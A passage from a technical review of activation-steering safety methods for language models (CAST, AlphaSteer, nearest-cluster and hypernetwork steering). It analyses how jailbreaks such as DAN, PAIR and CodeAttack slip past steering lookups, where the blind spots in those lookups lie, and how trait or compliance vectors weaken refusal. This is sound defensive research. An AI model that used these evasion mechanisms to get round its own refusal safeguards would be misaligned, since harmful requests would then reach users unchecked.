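| Steering | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
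| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

AlphaSteer protected the model almost as well as the fixed vector did, and it preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness. Results on Gemma-2-9B were similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer was weaker against harmful requests written in code. The steered model refused 63% of them, although the unsteered model refused none. Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models with more than 9 billion parameters.

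The refusal rate still depends on the overall strength λ. Under an attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% of prompts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. Under a different attack, λ = 0.1 was enough for it to refuse 99%. A strength tuned on one kind of attack may therefore be too low for another.

AlphaSteer did less well in the toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, scoring 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B, slightly worse than the fixed vector's 14.2%. They argue that a full matrix has too many parameters to fit reliably when data is scarce.

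### Choosing a stored direction

CAST, DSAS with a fixed vector and AlphaSteer all push along one direction at a given layer. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead stores several directions and selects among them. It works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. A head's activations for truthful answers, for example, may form several clusters, and a single average direction would point toward only some of them.

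For each head, the method groups the activations from desired examples into two to six clusters, and does the same for undesired examples. It then pairs each undesired cluster with a desired one and takes the direction from the centre of the undesired cluster to the centre of the desired one. Of all the possible ways to pair the clusters, it keeps the one whose directions are most similar to each other. With six clusters of each type, there are 720 ways, few enough to check them all.

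When the model runs, the nearest-cluster version finds the cluster centre closest to the latest token's activation and adds the direction for that centre's pair. It does this only at the heads where a linear probe best separates desired from undesired examples.

Wang and colleagues fitted directions to half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested on the other half. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always declines to comment is truthful but uninformative. Across six models, nearest-cluster steering raised this score by an average of 28.5% over no steering. A single direction applied to individual heads raised it by 16.2%.

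A safety test on Llama 3 8B used directions fitted to safe and unsafe responses from a separate dataset. The model replied safely to 74% of malicious prompts without steering, 79% with a single direction and 85% with nearest-cluster steering. A different version, which picks the stored direction most closely aligned with the activation, did better on truthfulness but no better than the single direction on safety.

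Nearest-cluster steering determines which direction to steer in, but not whether to steer. It also pushes activations that are already close to a desired cluster, so it does not by itself prevent unnecessary edits.

### Generating a new direction

A small network can generate a new steering direction instead of retrieving a stored one. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for models that take images as well as text. They argue that a single vector is too coarse because a safe reply depends on the request. For example, a model should refuse to help with a crime but suggest seeing a doctor when asked about medication.

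Each training query is given two endings, one showing the desired behaviour and the other the undesired behaviour. The steering vector for that query is the difference between the activations at the ends of the two texts. A new query has no such endings, because writing them would require knowing what kind of reply is appropriate. A two-layer network therefore learns to predict the steering vector from the activation at the query's last token alone.

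For safety, Parekh and colleagues trained the network on 80% of a benchmark of 1,531 queries covering 12 scenarios. The network reads the activation at layer 30, and its output goes into layer 15 for every token of the reply. It can use a later layer to steer an earlier one because the model processes the query through all its layers before the reply begins. Because training minimises the squared error, the network tends to return an average when similar activations had different target vectors. A query that could be either criminal or medical may therefore get a blend of the two steering vectors.

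*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) is a larger version of this idea, in which a developer describes the desired behaviour in words. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates parameters for another network. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model being steered. It takes in a written instruction, such as to answer in C++ syntax, and the steered model's activations for the user's prompt at layer 20. It then outputs a vector, which the method adds at that layer for all tokens.

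Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 instructions, each with many user prompts, to make the steered model produce the expected text. An automatic judge scored replies from 0 to 2 on how well they followed the user's prompt and the steering instruction, and on fluency. For Gemma-2-9B, the combined score was 1.09 for instructions from the training data and 0.93 for new ones. A difference-in-means vector, made separately for each instruction, scored 0.32. Without access to the user's prompt or the model's activations, the hypernetwork's score on new instructions fell to 0.63, so much of its advantage came from adapting to the input. The instructions covered a broad range of concepts, but the tests did not measure whether the model refused harmful requests.

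### What a lookup returns for an unfamiliar input

None of these methods has a separate output for "unlike anything in the training data". The design determines what happens instead.

| Method | Output for an unfamiliar activation | Can it leave the activation unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAST | The full behaviour vector or nothing, depending on the side of the threshold | Yes |
| DSAS | A fraction of the usual edit, between 0 and 1 | Almost, when the gate is close to 0 |
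| AlphaSteer | A multiple of r, which can be zero or negative | Yes |
| Nearest-cluster steering | The direction of the closest cluster, however far away it is | No |
| Prediction network or hypernetwork | Whatever vector the network computes | Only if the output happens to be zero |

The output of the gate in DSAS depends only on an activation's distance from the probe's boundary and which side it is on. An activation unlike any training example can be far from the boundary, in which case it gets almost all of the edit or almost none, rather than an intermediate amount.

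When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on maths problems, an unfamiliar input for it, the steered models solved none of the 200 problems, 100 from each of two benchmarks, because CAST treated them as harmful and induced refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, CAST steered when an activation's similarity to the condition vector fell below a threshold, and most maths problems fell below it. Under such a rule, any activation nearly perpendicular to the condition vector triggers a refusal, whatever the prompt is about. CAST does not always fail this way. It preserved Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a broad knowledge test when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity.

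Lee and colleagues show that a developer can reverse the comparison to make a model refuse everything except one category, such as health questions. The model also refuses requests in categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. The method worked better when the permitted category was very different in meaning from the others.

AlphaSteer worked better on unfamiliar maths. When Sheng and colleagues removed all maths problems from its benign data, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 84% of one set, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 91% instead of 95%. The remaining benign prompts covered most of the relevant space. On average, 92% of the squared length of a maths activation was within the main directions of the benign data, compared with 97% when that data included maths.

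The model needs enough benign examples to keep answering harmless questions. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 91% to 58%. Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the linear regression with a two-layer network, but the model then answered only 64% of those questions, which they attribute to overfitting.

Developers usually fit a lookup to activations from the unedited model, but steering at one layer changes the activations that later layers receive. Wang and colleagues warn that their stored clusters may no longer fit these activations. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gates with the earlier edits in place and got broadly similar results, which suggests that the mismatch did little harm in their tests.

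All these results concern inputs that happened to differ from the training data. An attacker can deliberately search for a harmful prompt whose activation gets little steering, like (1, 0.5, 0) in the example.

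## Why adversarial prompts can defeat that decision

A learned lookup classifies a request as harmful or harmless based on an activation. Developers fit it to classify a sample of prompts correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that it will classify every other prompt correctly. An attacker looks for a harmful request that the lookup classifies as harmless.

### The gap between the lookup and the request

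Fitting the lookup constrains its answers only on the examples used. For any other activation, the answer depends on the form of the function, which in AlphaSteer is linear. Developers choose that form because it is easy to fit, and the form has no particular connection to what makes a request harmful.

The examples may also share features that have nothing to do with harm, such as the language they are in. Yu, Do and colleagues (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, 2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests even with the refusal direction removed. This made the models more resistant to attack, but some adversarial prompts still worked on Llama-3-8B, often by leading it to reply in another language or in colloquial dialect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and recommend more varied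 ones. That would probably help with those languages and dialects, but the new sample would also be finite, so it could still miss other kinds of prompt.

An adversarial prompt still has to draw out the prohibited help, so the model must represent what is being requested at some point. A lookup that always found this information would be very hard to evade, but the information may be in components of the activation that the lookup ignores, or may appear only in later layers or tokens. For example, a probe that reads one direction of a 4,096-dimensional activation is unaffected by changes in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it. The attacker cannot set those components at will, because every activation has to come from some text, so how much they can exploit this blind spot is an empirical question.

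A harmful request can get past a lookup in three ways. The simplified model from earlier refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 5. Suppose the lookup adds 4 to that projection whenever it classifies a prompt as harmful.

- **The lookup misses the request.** The projection is 2, the lookup adds nothing, and the model answers.
- **The push is too weak.** The projection is 0.5 and the lookup adds 4, but 4.5 is still below the threshold.
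- **The harm develops later.** The lookup reads the activation while the conversation still looks harmless, and does not read it again.

### Requests that the lookup misses

AlphaSteer's benign constraint, ΔH_b = 0, shows what a miss can cost. Suppose a harmful request has an activation h that is a weighted sum of the benign activations in H_b, so that h = H_bc for some list of weights c. Then

λΔh = λ(ΔH_b)c = 0

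for every steering strength λ. The property that protects benign activations exactly also leaves this request entirely unsteered, and a developer cannot fix that by steering harder. This is an inference from the construction. Sheng and colleagues do not report finding such a request.

The unsteered region is also larger than the cluster of benign activations. The weights in c can be large or negative, so h can be far from every benign example and still get no steering. However, AlphaSteer fits a separate matrix at each steered layer, and a request avoids steering completely only if its activation falls in the unsteered region at every one of those layers.

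In practice the constraint is only approximate, so a harmful request among the benign activations may get a small push, which a larger λ would increase. But the steering vector is (w·h)r, so a harmless prompt with the same w·h gets the same push at every λ. For that pair of prompts, AlphaSteer has the same problem as a fixed vector.

CAST and DSAS also have regions of activation space where they apply little or no steering. Any lookup that leaves harmless prompts alone must have such a region, and its safety depends on the activations of harmful requests staying outside it.

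Some jailbreaks come close to benign prompts by at least some measures. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measures two signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One is the projection onto a harmfulness direction extracted at the last token of the instruction. The other is the projection onto the refusal direction, extracted at a formatting token just after the instruction. In Llama's late layers, these directions are far enough apart that a prompt can produce one signal without the other. The table describes successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama.

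| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Signals early in the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Both strong |
| DAN (the model is told to play a persona) | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack (the request is disguised as a coding task) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

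A probe for harmfulness alone would tend to miss the PAIR prompts, and one for refusal alone would tend to miss the DAN prompts. Even a probe that combined the two would have little signal for detecting CodeAttack prompts, because they cluster with benign ones on both measures. In the same paper's tests, CAST lowered CodeAttack's success rate on Llama only from 35.0% to 34.3%, as one would expect if it rarely recognised these prompts.

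AlphaSteer might still steer CodeAttack prompts, because Chua and colleagues compared the prompts along only two directions at a late layer, whereas AlphaSteer uses many more directions at middle layers. It might detect that the prompts look like code, for example, but harmless programming questions do too, so relying on this would risk making the model refuse them. Sheng and colleagues provide some evidence in AlphaSteer's favour. They examined a jailbreak prompt whose activation was at the boundary between the benign and malicious clusters, and found that the model answered it without steering but refused with steering.

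Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts would produce both signals. DAN and PAIR prompts moved toward the plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed among the benign ones. According to Chua and colleagues, this training amplifies an existing signal, and there is almost none to amplify when an activation is nearly perpendicular to both directions. A lookup that reads the same two directions would have the same difficulty.

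### Pushes that are too weak

A steering method can recognise a harmful request and still fail because its edit is too small to change the reply. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on harmful requests written in cipher, Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them when steered with the fixed refusal vector, but only 63% with AlphaSteer. Both methods steer along the same direction, so that direction could produce refusal, but AlphaSteer's edit along it was too small for the other 37%. The strength of AlphaSteer's edit varies by degrees, so there is no sharp line between a weak edit and a failure to recognise the request.

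The necessary strength varies even between attacks that look similar. At λ = 0.45, Llama refused 88% of prompts whose text was scrambled in one way and 18% of those scrambled in another. A developer has to set λ before knowing which attack will come.

Real models do not have the simplified model's clean threshold. Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts produced a refusal signal, but the model answered anyway. This does not fit well with their paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It also suggests that a developer could restore the projection to a normal level and still not get a refusal, if the model's response also depends on other components.

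### Harm that develops after the reading

A check that reads only the prompt, like the one in CAST, cannot respond to what the model writes next. The measurements in *HARC* suggest that such a check misses useful information.

Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They computed a second harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and benign replies, and a second refusal direction from the difference between refusals and harmful replies. Along these directions, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts looked like replies to plain harmful requests, although the prompts themselves had not looked like plain harmful requests. Replies to CodeAttack prompts also differed from benign replies, but less clearly.

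Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while producing it, too late to change its response. A more modest reading is that harmful text is detectable in the activations of any model that processes it. On either reading, a lookup that keeps checking during the reply uses information that was missing at the end of the prompt.

To use that information, the developer has to hold text back from the user or accept that part of a harmful reply may get out, because some of the reply already exists by the time the signal appears. The edit must also turn a reply that has begun to comply into a refusal, which is possible in at least some cases. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from their specially trained Llama-3-8B, the model sometimes began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined to help.

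Checking both the prompt and the reply may add less protection than expected. Chua and colleagues trained some versions of their models on only the prompt signals and others on only the reply signals. Averaged over several attacks, each version cut the success rate about as much as training on both did, although the versions differed in which attacks they handled best. Chua and colleagues leave open how to defend against an attack that suppresses both signals, so that the model treats the request and its own answer as benign.

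### What jailbreaks do to activations

Two studies found that the ways different jailbreaks change activations have much in common, so a lookup may not have to learn each jailbreak separately. This helps explain why AlphaSteer worked against attacks absent from its training data.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a given model, they ran requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the instruction. This average, called a jailbreak vector, describes how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's activations.

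In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types of jailbreak pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Vectors for an ineffective jailbreak (translation into Italian) and for an unrelated concept (happiness) were much less similar to the rest. Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak from the activations also stopped other types. When Ball and colleagues tested this on prompts that had previously succeeded, between 0.1% and 4.5% still worked, depending on the model and averaged over the vectors, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length.

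A cosine similarity of 0.6 means that the part of one vector that points along the other makes up only 36% of its squared length, so the two vectors can still differ considerably. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues plotted the shifts for individual prompts and found that they clustered by type of jailbreak. So the types share a component, but each also has features of its own.

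The shared component appears to include a weaker harmfulness signal. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the projection onto a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues removed this direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the subtraction test. In Vicuna 13B, the share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48%, so most of the protection from subtracting the vectors depended on that direction. In MPT 7B, the share rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so the protection there must have come from something else.

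The jailbreak types that lowered the harmfulness signal most did not have the highest success rates, and one that lowered it relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B worked on 96% of requests. Jailbreaks therefore often succeed by lowering this signal, but they can also succeed in other ways.

Yu and colleagues tested four attack methods on three other models and compared the resulting shifts in activations with the refusal direction. In all three models, successful attacks moved activations against that direction much more than chance would predict. The researchers then reran the successful adversarial prompts while resetting the activations' projection onto the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. All four methods became far less effective.

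This is strong evidence that the attacks work largely by weakening refusal, but weaker evidence that the reset would work as a defence, because Yu and colleagues applied it to prompts they already knew were attacks. Applying it to every prompt would give harmless questions the projection of a harmful request and probably cause over-refusal. To apply it selectively, a developer needs a lookup that can recognise attacks.

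Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation of the activations. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, measuring how far each moved the model from refusing toward complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging.

However, outranking random directions is weak evidence that a direction is close to the worst one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with the worst direction. If the effect of a small perturbation is proportional to its component along the worst direction, the most damaging of 99 random directions would have about 4% of the worst possible effect, and a direction with 10% would normally rank above them all. The test shows that removing the refusal direction is unusually damaging,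 so training can use it as a substitute for an attack that takes more compute. It doesn't show that other perturbations are less damaging, so a defence against this one may not protect against worse ones.

The two studies seem to conflict with *HARC*, in which different attacks suppressed different signals. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Ball and colleagues worked at middle layers, and Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama are most alike around layer 12 and separate in later layers. Where the directions nearly coincide, suppressing one looks much like suppressing the other.

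Either way, these similarities come from attacks on models without steering. No lookup read the shared component in those models, so attackers had no reason to avoid it. When a lookup does read it, attackers have more reason to use jailbreaks that work without it, and the results for MPT 7B and CodeAttack suggest that such jailbreaks exist.

### Steered states that no prompt can reproduce

Part of this evidence comes from editing activations directly, which someone typing prompts cannot do. One could object that removing refusal this way puts the model in a state no prompt would produce, and so is not evidence about adversarial prompts. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues supports the claim that no prompt would produce that state.

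Take two prompts, x and x′. Let the steered activation be what the model computes for x with a fixed vector added at every token, and let the natural activation be what it computes for x′ without steering. The squared distance between them depends on the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖natural(x′; Θ) − steered(x; Θ)‖²

The two activations are equal if and only if g(Θ) = 0. If the model's MLPs use a suitably smooth function, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which g is positive, so g is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of making the two activations equal.

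The conclusion extends to all prompts that fit in the context window, because there are finitely many of them and a finite sum of zero probabilities is zero. Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work to extend the result from random weights to a trained model. In that work, Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite amount of training by gradient descent preserves a closely related property.

The theorem has versions for a random steering vector, for one computed by difference in means, and for one chosen to make the two activations match at one token. In the last case, the activations still almost surely differ at the next token.

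However, different activations can produce the same behaviour. Nikolaou and colleagues show that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations. This is true even of "How do I bake bread?" and "How can I bake bread?", which a model will usually answer in the same way. If a model always picks its most probable next token, any state close enough to a steered state leads to the same next token, unless two tokens are tied for most probable. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work whether any prompt can produce such a nearby state.

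The experiments looked for matches in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusal and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. To recover a prompt from its activations, an algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. The algorithm considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the search did not cover all prompts.

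When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original prompt. Without steering, the model responded to that prompt normally, for example by refusing. The model therefore behaved quite differently in the steered state than in the nearest natural state they found, so distance between activations is a poor predictor of behaviour.

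Mishra and colleagues also tried a known type of jailbreak that relies on examples in the prompt. With enough examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to answer harmful requests, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, they asked the same model to copy a steered reply, and it did so word for word with different activations. Copying gives the user nothing new, but it proves that a model can produce the same output from different internal states.

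A larger comparison used 572 harmful requests to test a simple text-based attack that influences how the reply begins. The attack succeeded on 77% to 99.7% of requests in six ordinary chat models, while steering succeeded on 98% to 100%. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, and by that measure some of the models complied with about half the requests without any attack. A seventh model, which its developers had trained to withstand perturbations of its activations, resisted the text attack completely, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests.

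The seventh model supports Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that success with steering does not imply that a prompt can achieve the same thing. The other six show why the objection fails as a defence of steered models. An attacker only needs to get a harmful reply, and many different internal states can lead to one, so the attacker does not have to reproduce a particular state.

The theorem also doesn't cover the most worrying failure of a learned lookup, which is missing a harmful request and returning zero. The theorem assumes that a fixed vector is added at every token. When the lookup returns zero, the model's activations are the natural ones for that prompt, so the attacker can produce them by typing the prompt.

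## How steered models fare in tests with adversarial prompts

Several studies from 2026 tested models that researchers had steered for purposes other than safety, such as expressing a personality trait or refusing fewer harmless requests. Small changes to a prompt often weakened the effect of steering. Steering also often made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, although some vectors made them less likely to succeed. Newer methods prevent much of the loss of safety.

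### Altered questions

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether steering survives small changes to the wording of a question. They used yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, and steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters toward the answer that fits the trait. Three programs then altered each question to make that answer less likely. They substituted synonyms, changed individual characters or inserted words generated by another language model. A similarity check rejected changes that made the question too different from the original.

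Let L(x) be the log-odds that the model gives the intended answer to question x. The steering gain is

G(x) = L(x) with steering − L(x) without steering

A positive gain means the vector pushes the model in the right direction. The largest failure was in Qwen3-14B with a self-improvement vector, where the gain was positive on 74% of questions before the changes and only 10% afterwards. In about a third of the main results, the share of questions with a positive gain barely changed, often because it was already close to 50%, meaning the vector did no better than chance on the original questions.

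The attack success rates are often above 80%, but they are harder to interpret. An attack succeeded if it lowered the probability of the intended answer to 30% or less, which it could do by changing what the unsteered model would say. For example, on questions about following a religion, Qwen3-14B gave the intended answer an average probability of 0.81 both without steering and with one of the vectors. The attack success rate was 72% even though there was almost no steering effect to remove.

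Le and Le compared four ways of computing the edit, and none was consistently robust. One, ODESteer, fits a function that scores how much an activation resembles those from the intended answers rather than the opposite ones. It then moves the activation in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. On Qwen3-14B, the altered questions reduced ODESteer's share of positive gains by 15 to 49 points, depending on the trait.

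The researchers also altered the questions used to extract the vectors and reran an automated method for choosing the layer to steer. According to the paper's abstract, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, although the detailed results include average shifts of up to 20. This matters to a developer whose training text is noisy, but a user's prompt cannot change the layer where a vector already in use is applied.

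Extracting vectors from altered questions restored some of the lost effect for two of the four methods, mainly on the larger models. But the automated method often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best.

### Steering against over-refusal

Developers may also steer a model away from refusal to reduce over-refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether this also weakens the refusals developers want to keep. They compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To protect proper refusals, they included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training data.

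The jailbreak test used 2,500 prompts, made by combining each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified the replies. The table gives the average of three runs before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector.

| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to jailbreak prompts |
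| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Testing only plain harmful requests would have revealed little sign of a problem in three of the four models. The other four methods also reduced the share of safe replies to jailbreak prompts on every model, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

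One of these methods removes the steering vector's overlap with a direction for proper refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, this kept the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests within 3 points of its original level, but the share for jailbreak prompts fell by 25 points.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that the model represents the jailbreak prompts much as it represents harmless ones. When they reduced the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B to two dimensions, those for harmful requests with a jailbreak attached were close to those for harmless requests. If so, an edit that makes the model answer harmless requests would also make it answer these. A two-dimensional plot omits most of the information in an activation, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the finding in *HARC* that some jailbreaks suppress the signals of harmfulness and refusal.

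### Steering toward compliance or JSON output

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied two edits that a developer might make to improve a product. One reduces refusals in general, using a vector extracted the same way as CAST's but pointing away from refusal. The other makes the model more likely to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They tested three models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and judged the responses with the benchmark's classifier.

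Compliance steering raised the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5% without any jailbreak. It also reduced the model's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. JSON steering, which has no obvious connection to safety, raised the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

Xiong and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which another model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the steered model's replies. The attacker had access to those replies but not to the activations or the steering vector. The main attack succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2-7B without steering, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. The attack alone accounts for most of these successes, but steering cut its failure rate from 23% to 5% and 11.25% respectively.

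Without steering, two other attacks, each run on 50 requests, succeeded on 10% and 20% of them. Compliance steering raised these rates to 20% and 34%, and JSON steering raised them to 14% and 26%. The increases for JSON steering are only two and three requests, which could easily be chance because these attacks involve random choices.

Both edits may work by changing the first few tokens of the reply. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the reply, where the model usually begins either to apologise or to answer. A vector that makes an opening bracket more likely makes "I'm sorry" less likely, and once the model has begun to answer, it tends to continue.

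### Vectors for unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited a wider range of vectors, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and two simple jailbreaks that add fixed text to each request, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

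In the most striking example, Qwen 14B gave unsafe replies to 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered toward self-awareness. Combining that steering with a simple jailbreak raised the rate to 80%. No vector in the audit raised the jailbreak's success rate by more than 57 percentage points, so the jailbreak alone must have succeeded on at least 23% of requests.

The 42% is also far from typical. Without a jailbreak, most vectors changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points in either direction. For Qwen 14B, the average absolute change across all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points without a jailbreak, and 20.6 and 15.6 points with the two jailbreaks.

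Other vectors made the models safer by this measure, cutting the attack success rate by up to 50 points. The reason is not obvious from the traits these vectors represent, which include willingness to coordinate with other AI systems and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so at least part of its apparent safety benefit came from a general tendency to refuse.

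### Random directions

Steering a model in a random direction can make it answer harmful requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to the activations of models that had refused every harmful request in the test. According to the paper's February 2026 revision, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt.

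The largest test applied 1,000 random steering directions to each of 100 harmful requests, with Qwen3-8B as judge. The average compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The steering vectors were large. The one added to Llama was three quarters as long as a typical activation at the steered layer, though the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point.

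A random vector is as likely to point toward refusal as away from it, but the models already refused every request before steering, so these tests could only detect harm. The averages show that large arbitrary edits can break refusal, but not whether such edits would help or hurt, on balance, against a jailbreak that already works half the time.

Korznikov and colleagues also got an average of 4.6% with 1,000 interpretable directions in Llama. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can label. Of these directions, 817 made the model answer at least one of the 100 requests, but none made it answer more than 35. A developer who tests a new vector on only a few harmful requests could easily miss the ones it makes the model answer.

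### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain both the harmful and the protective vectors by their overlap with the refusal direction. Adding λv to an activation changes its projection onto the refusal direction r̂ by

λ(r̂·v) = λ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the cosine is negative, steering pushes the model away from refusal, whatever trait the vector is for. If the cosine is positive, steering pushes the model toward refusal.

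In the simplified model that refuses when the projection exceeds 5, suppose a plain harmful request has a projection of 8 and a jailbreak lowers it to 5.5. The model refuses both versions. A steering vector that lowers every projection by 1 moves the plain request to 7, which the model still refuses, and the jailbreak to 4.5, which it answers. This could be why steering often has little effect on plain requests and a much larger effect on jailbreaks. Reversing the vector raises every projection by 1, so the model refuses more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests.

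To test the explanation, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how quickly the attack success rate rose with steering strength. For one of the two jailbreaks, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variance between vectors in five of the six models. In Qwen 14B, the attack success rate rose about 18 points less per unit of steering strength for each 0.1 difference in cosine similarity, with more similar vectors showing the slower rise. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, there was no clear relationship. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

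In a stronger test, Li and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector its component along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. The two results are compatible because the overlap can reliably indicate which vectors are dangerous even if most of the danger comes from something that tends to accompany it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector that opposes one may also oppose others. Later layers may also recreate the removed component.

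The results for random directions support the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful features from the sparse autoencoder had cosine similarities close to zero with a known refusal direction. They argue that steering interferes with how the middle layers compute whether to refuse. Overlap with a single refusal direction is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence is not evidence that a vector is safe.

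### Reducing the safety cost

One remedy is to change the examples used to extract the vector. Xiong and colleagues built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, plain harmful requests succeeded 36% of the time with the original compliance vector, 5% with the new one and 4% without steering. Under their main adaptive attack, the rates were 93% with the original vector, 76% with the new one and 73% without steering. The new vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 1%, about half of the original vector's very small reduction.

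Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start from an existing vector and learn which part of it to remove. They call their method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering. It searches for a unit vector u and replaces v with

v* = v − (u·v)u

This is the same subtraction as before, except that u comes from an optimisation instead of being the refusal direction. The optimisation makes refusals of harmful prompts as likely as possible, but the new vector must affect the intended trait in nearly the same way as the old one and must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. The method measures refusal by the probabilities of words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of a reply.

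Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had kept out of training. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
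| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

On average across the traits, the new vectors retained 88% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Steering raised the rate of false refusals by at most 3.2 points on a test of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions. The improvement also appeared on the three held-out jailbreaks.

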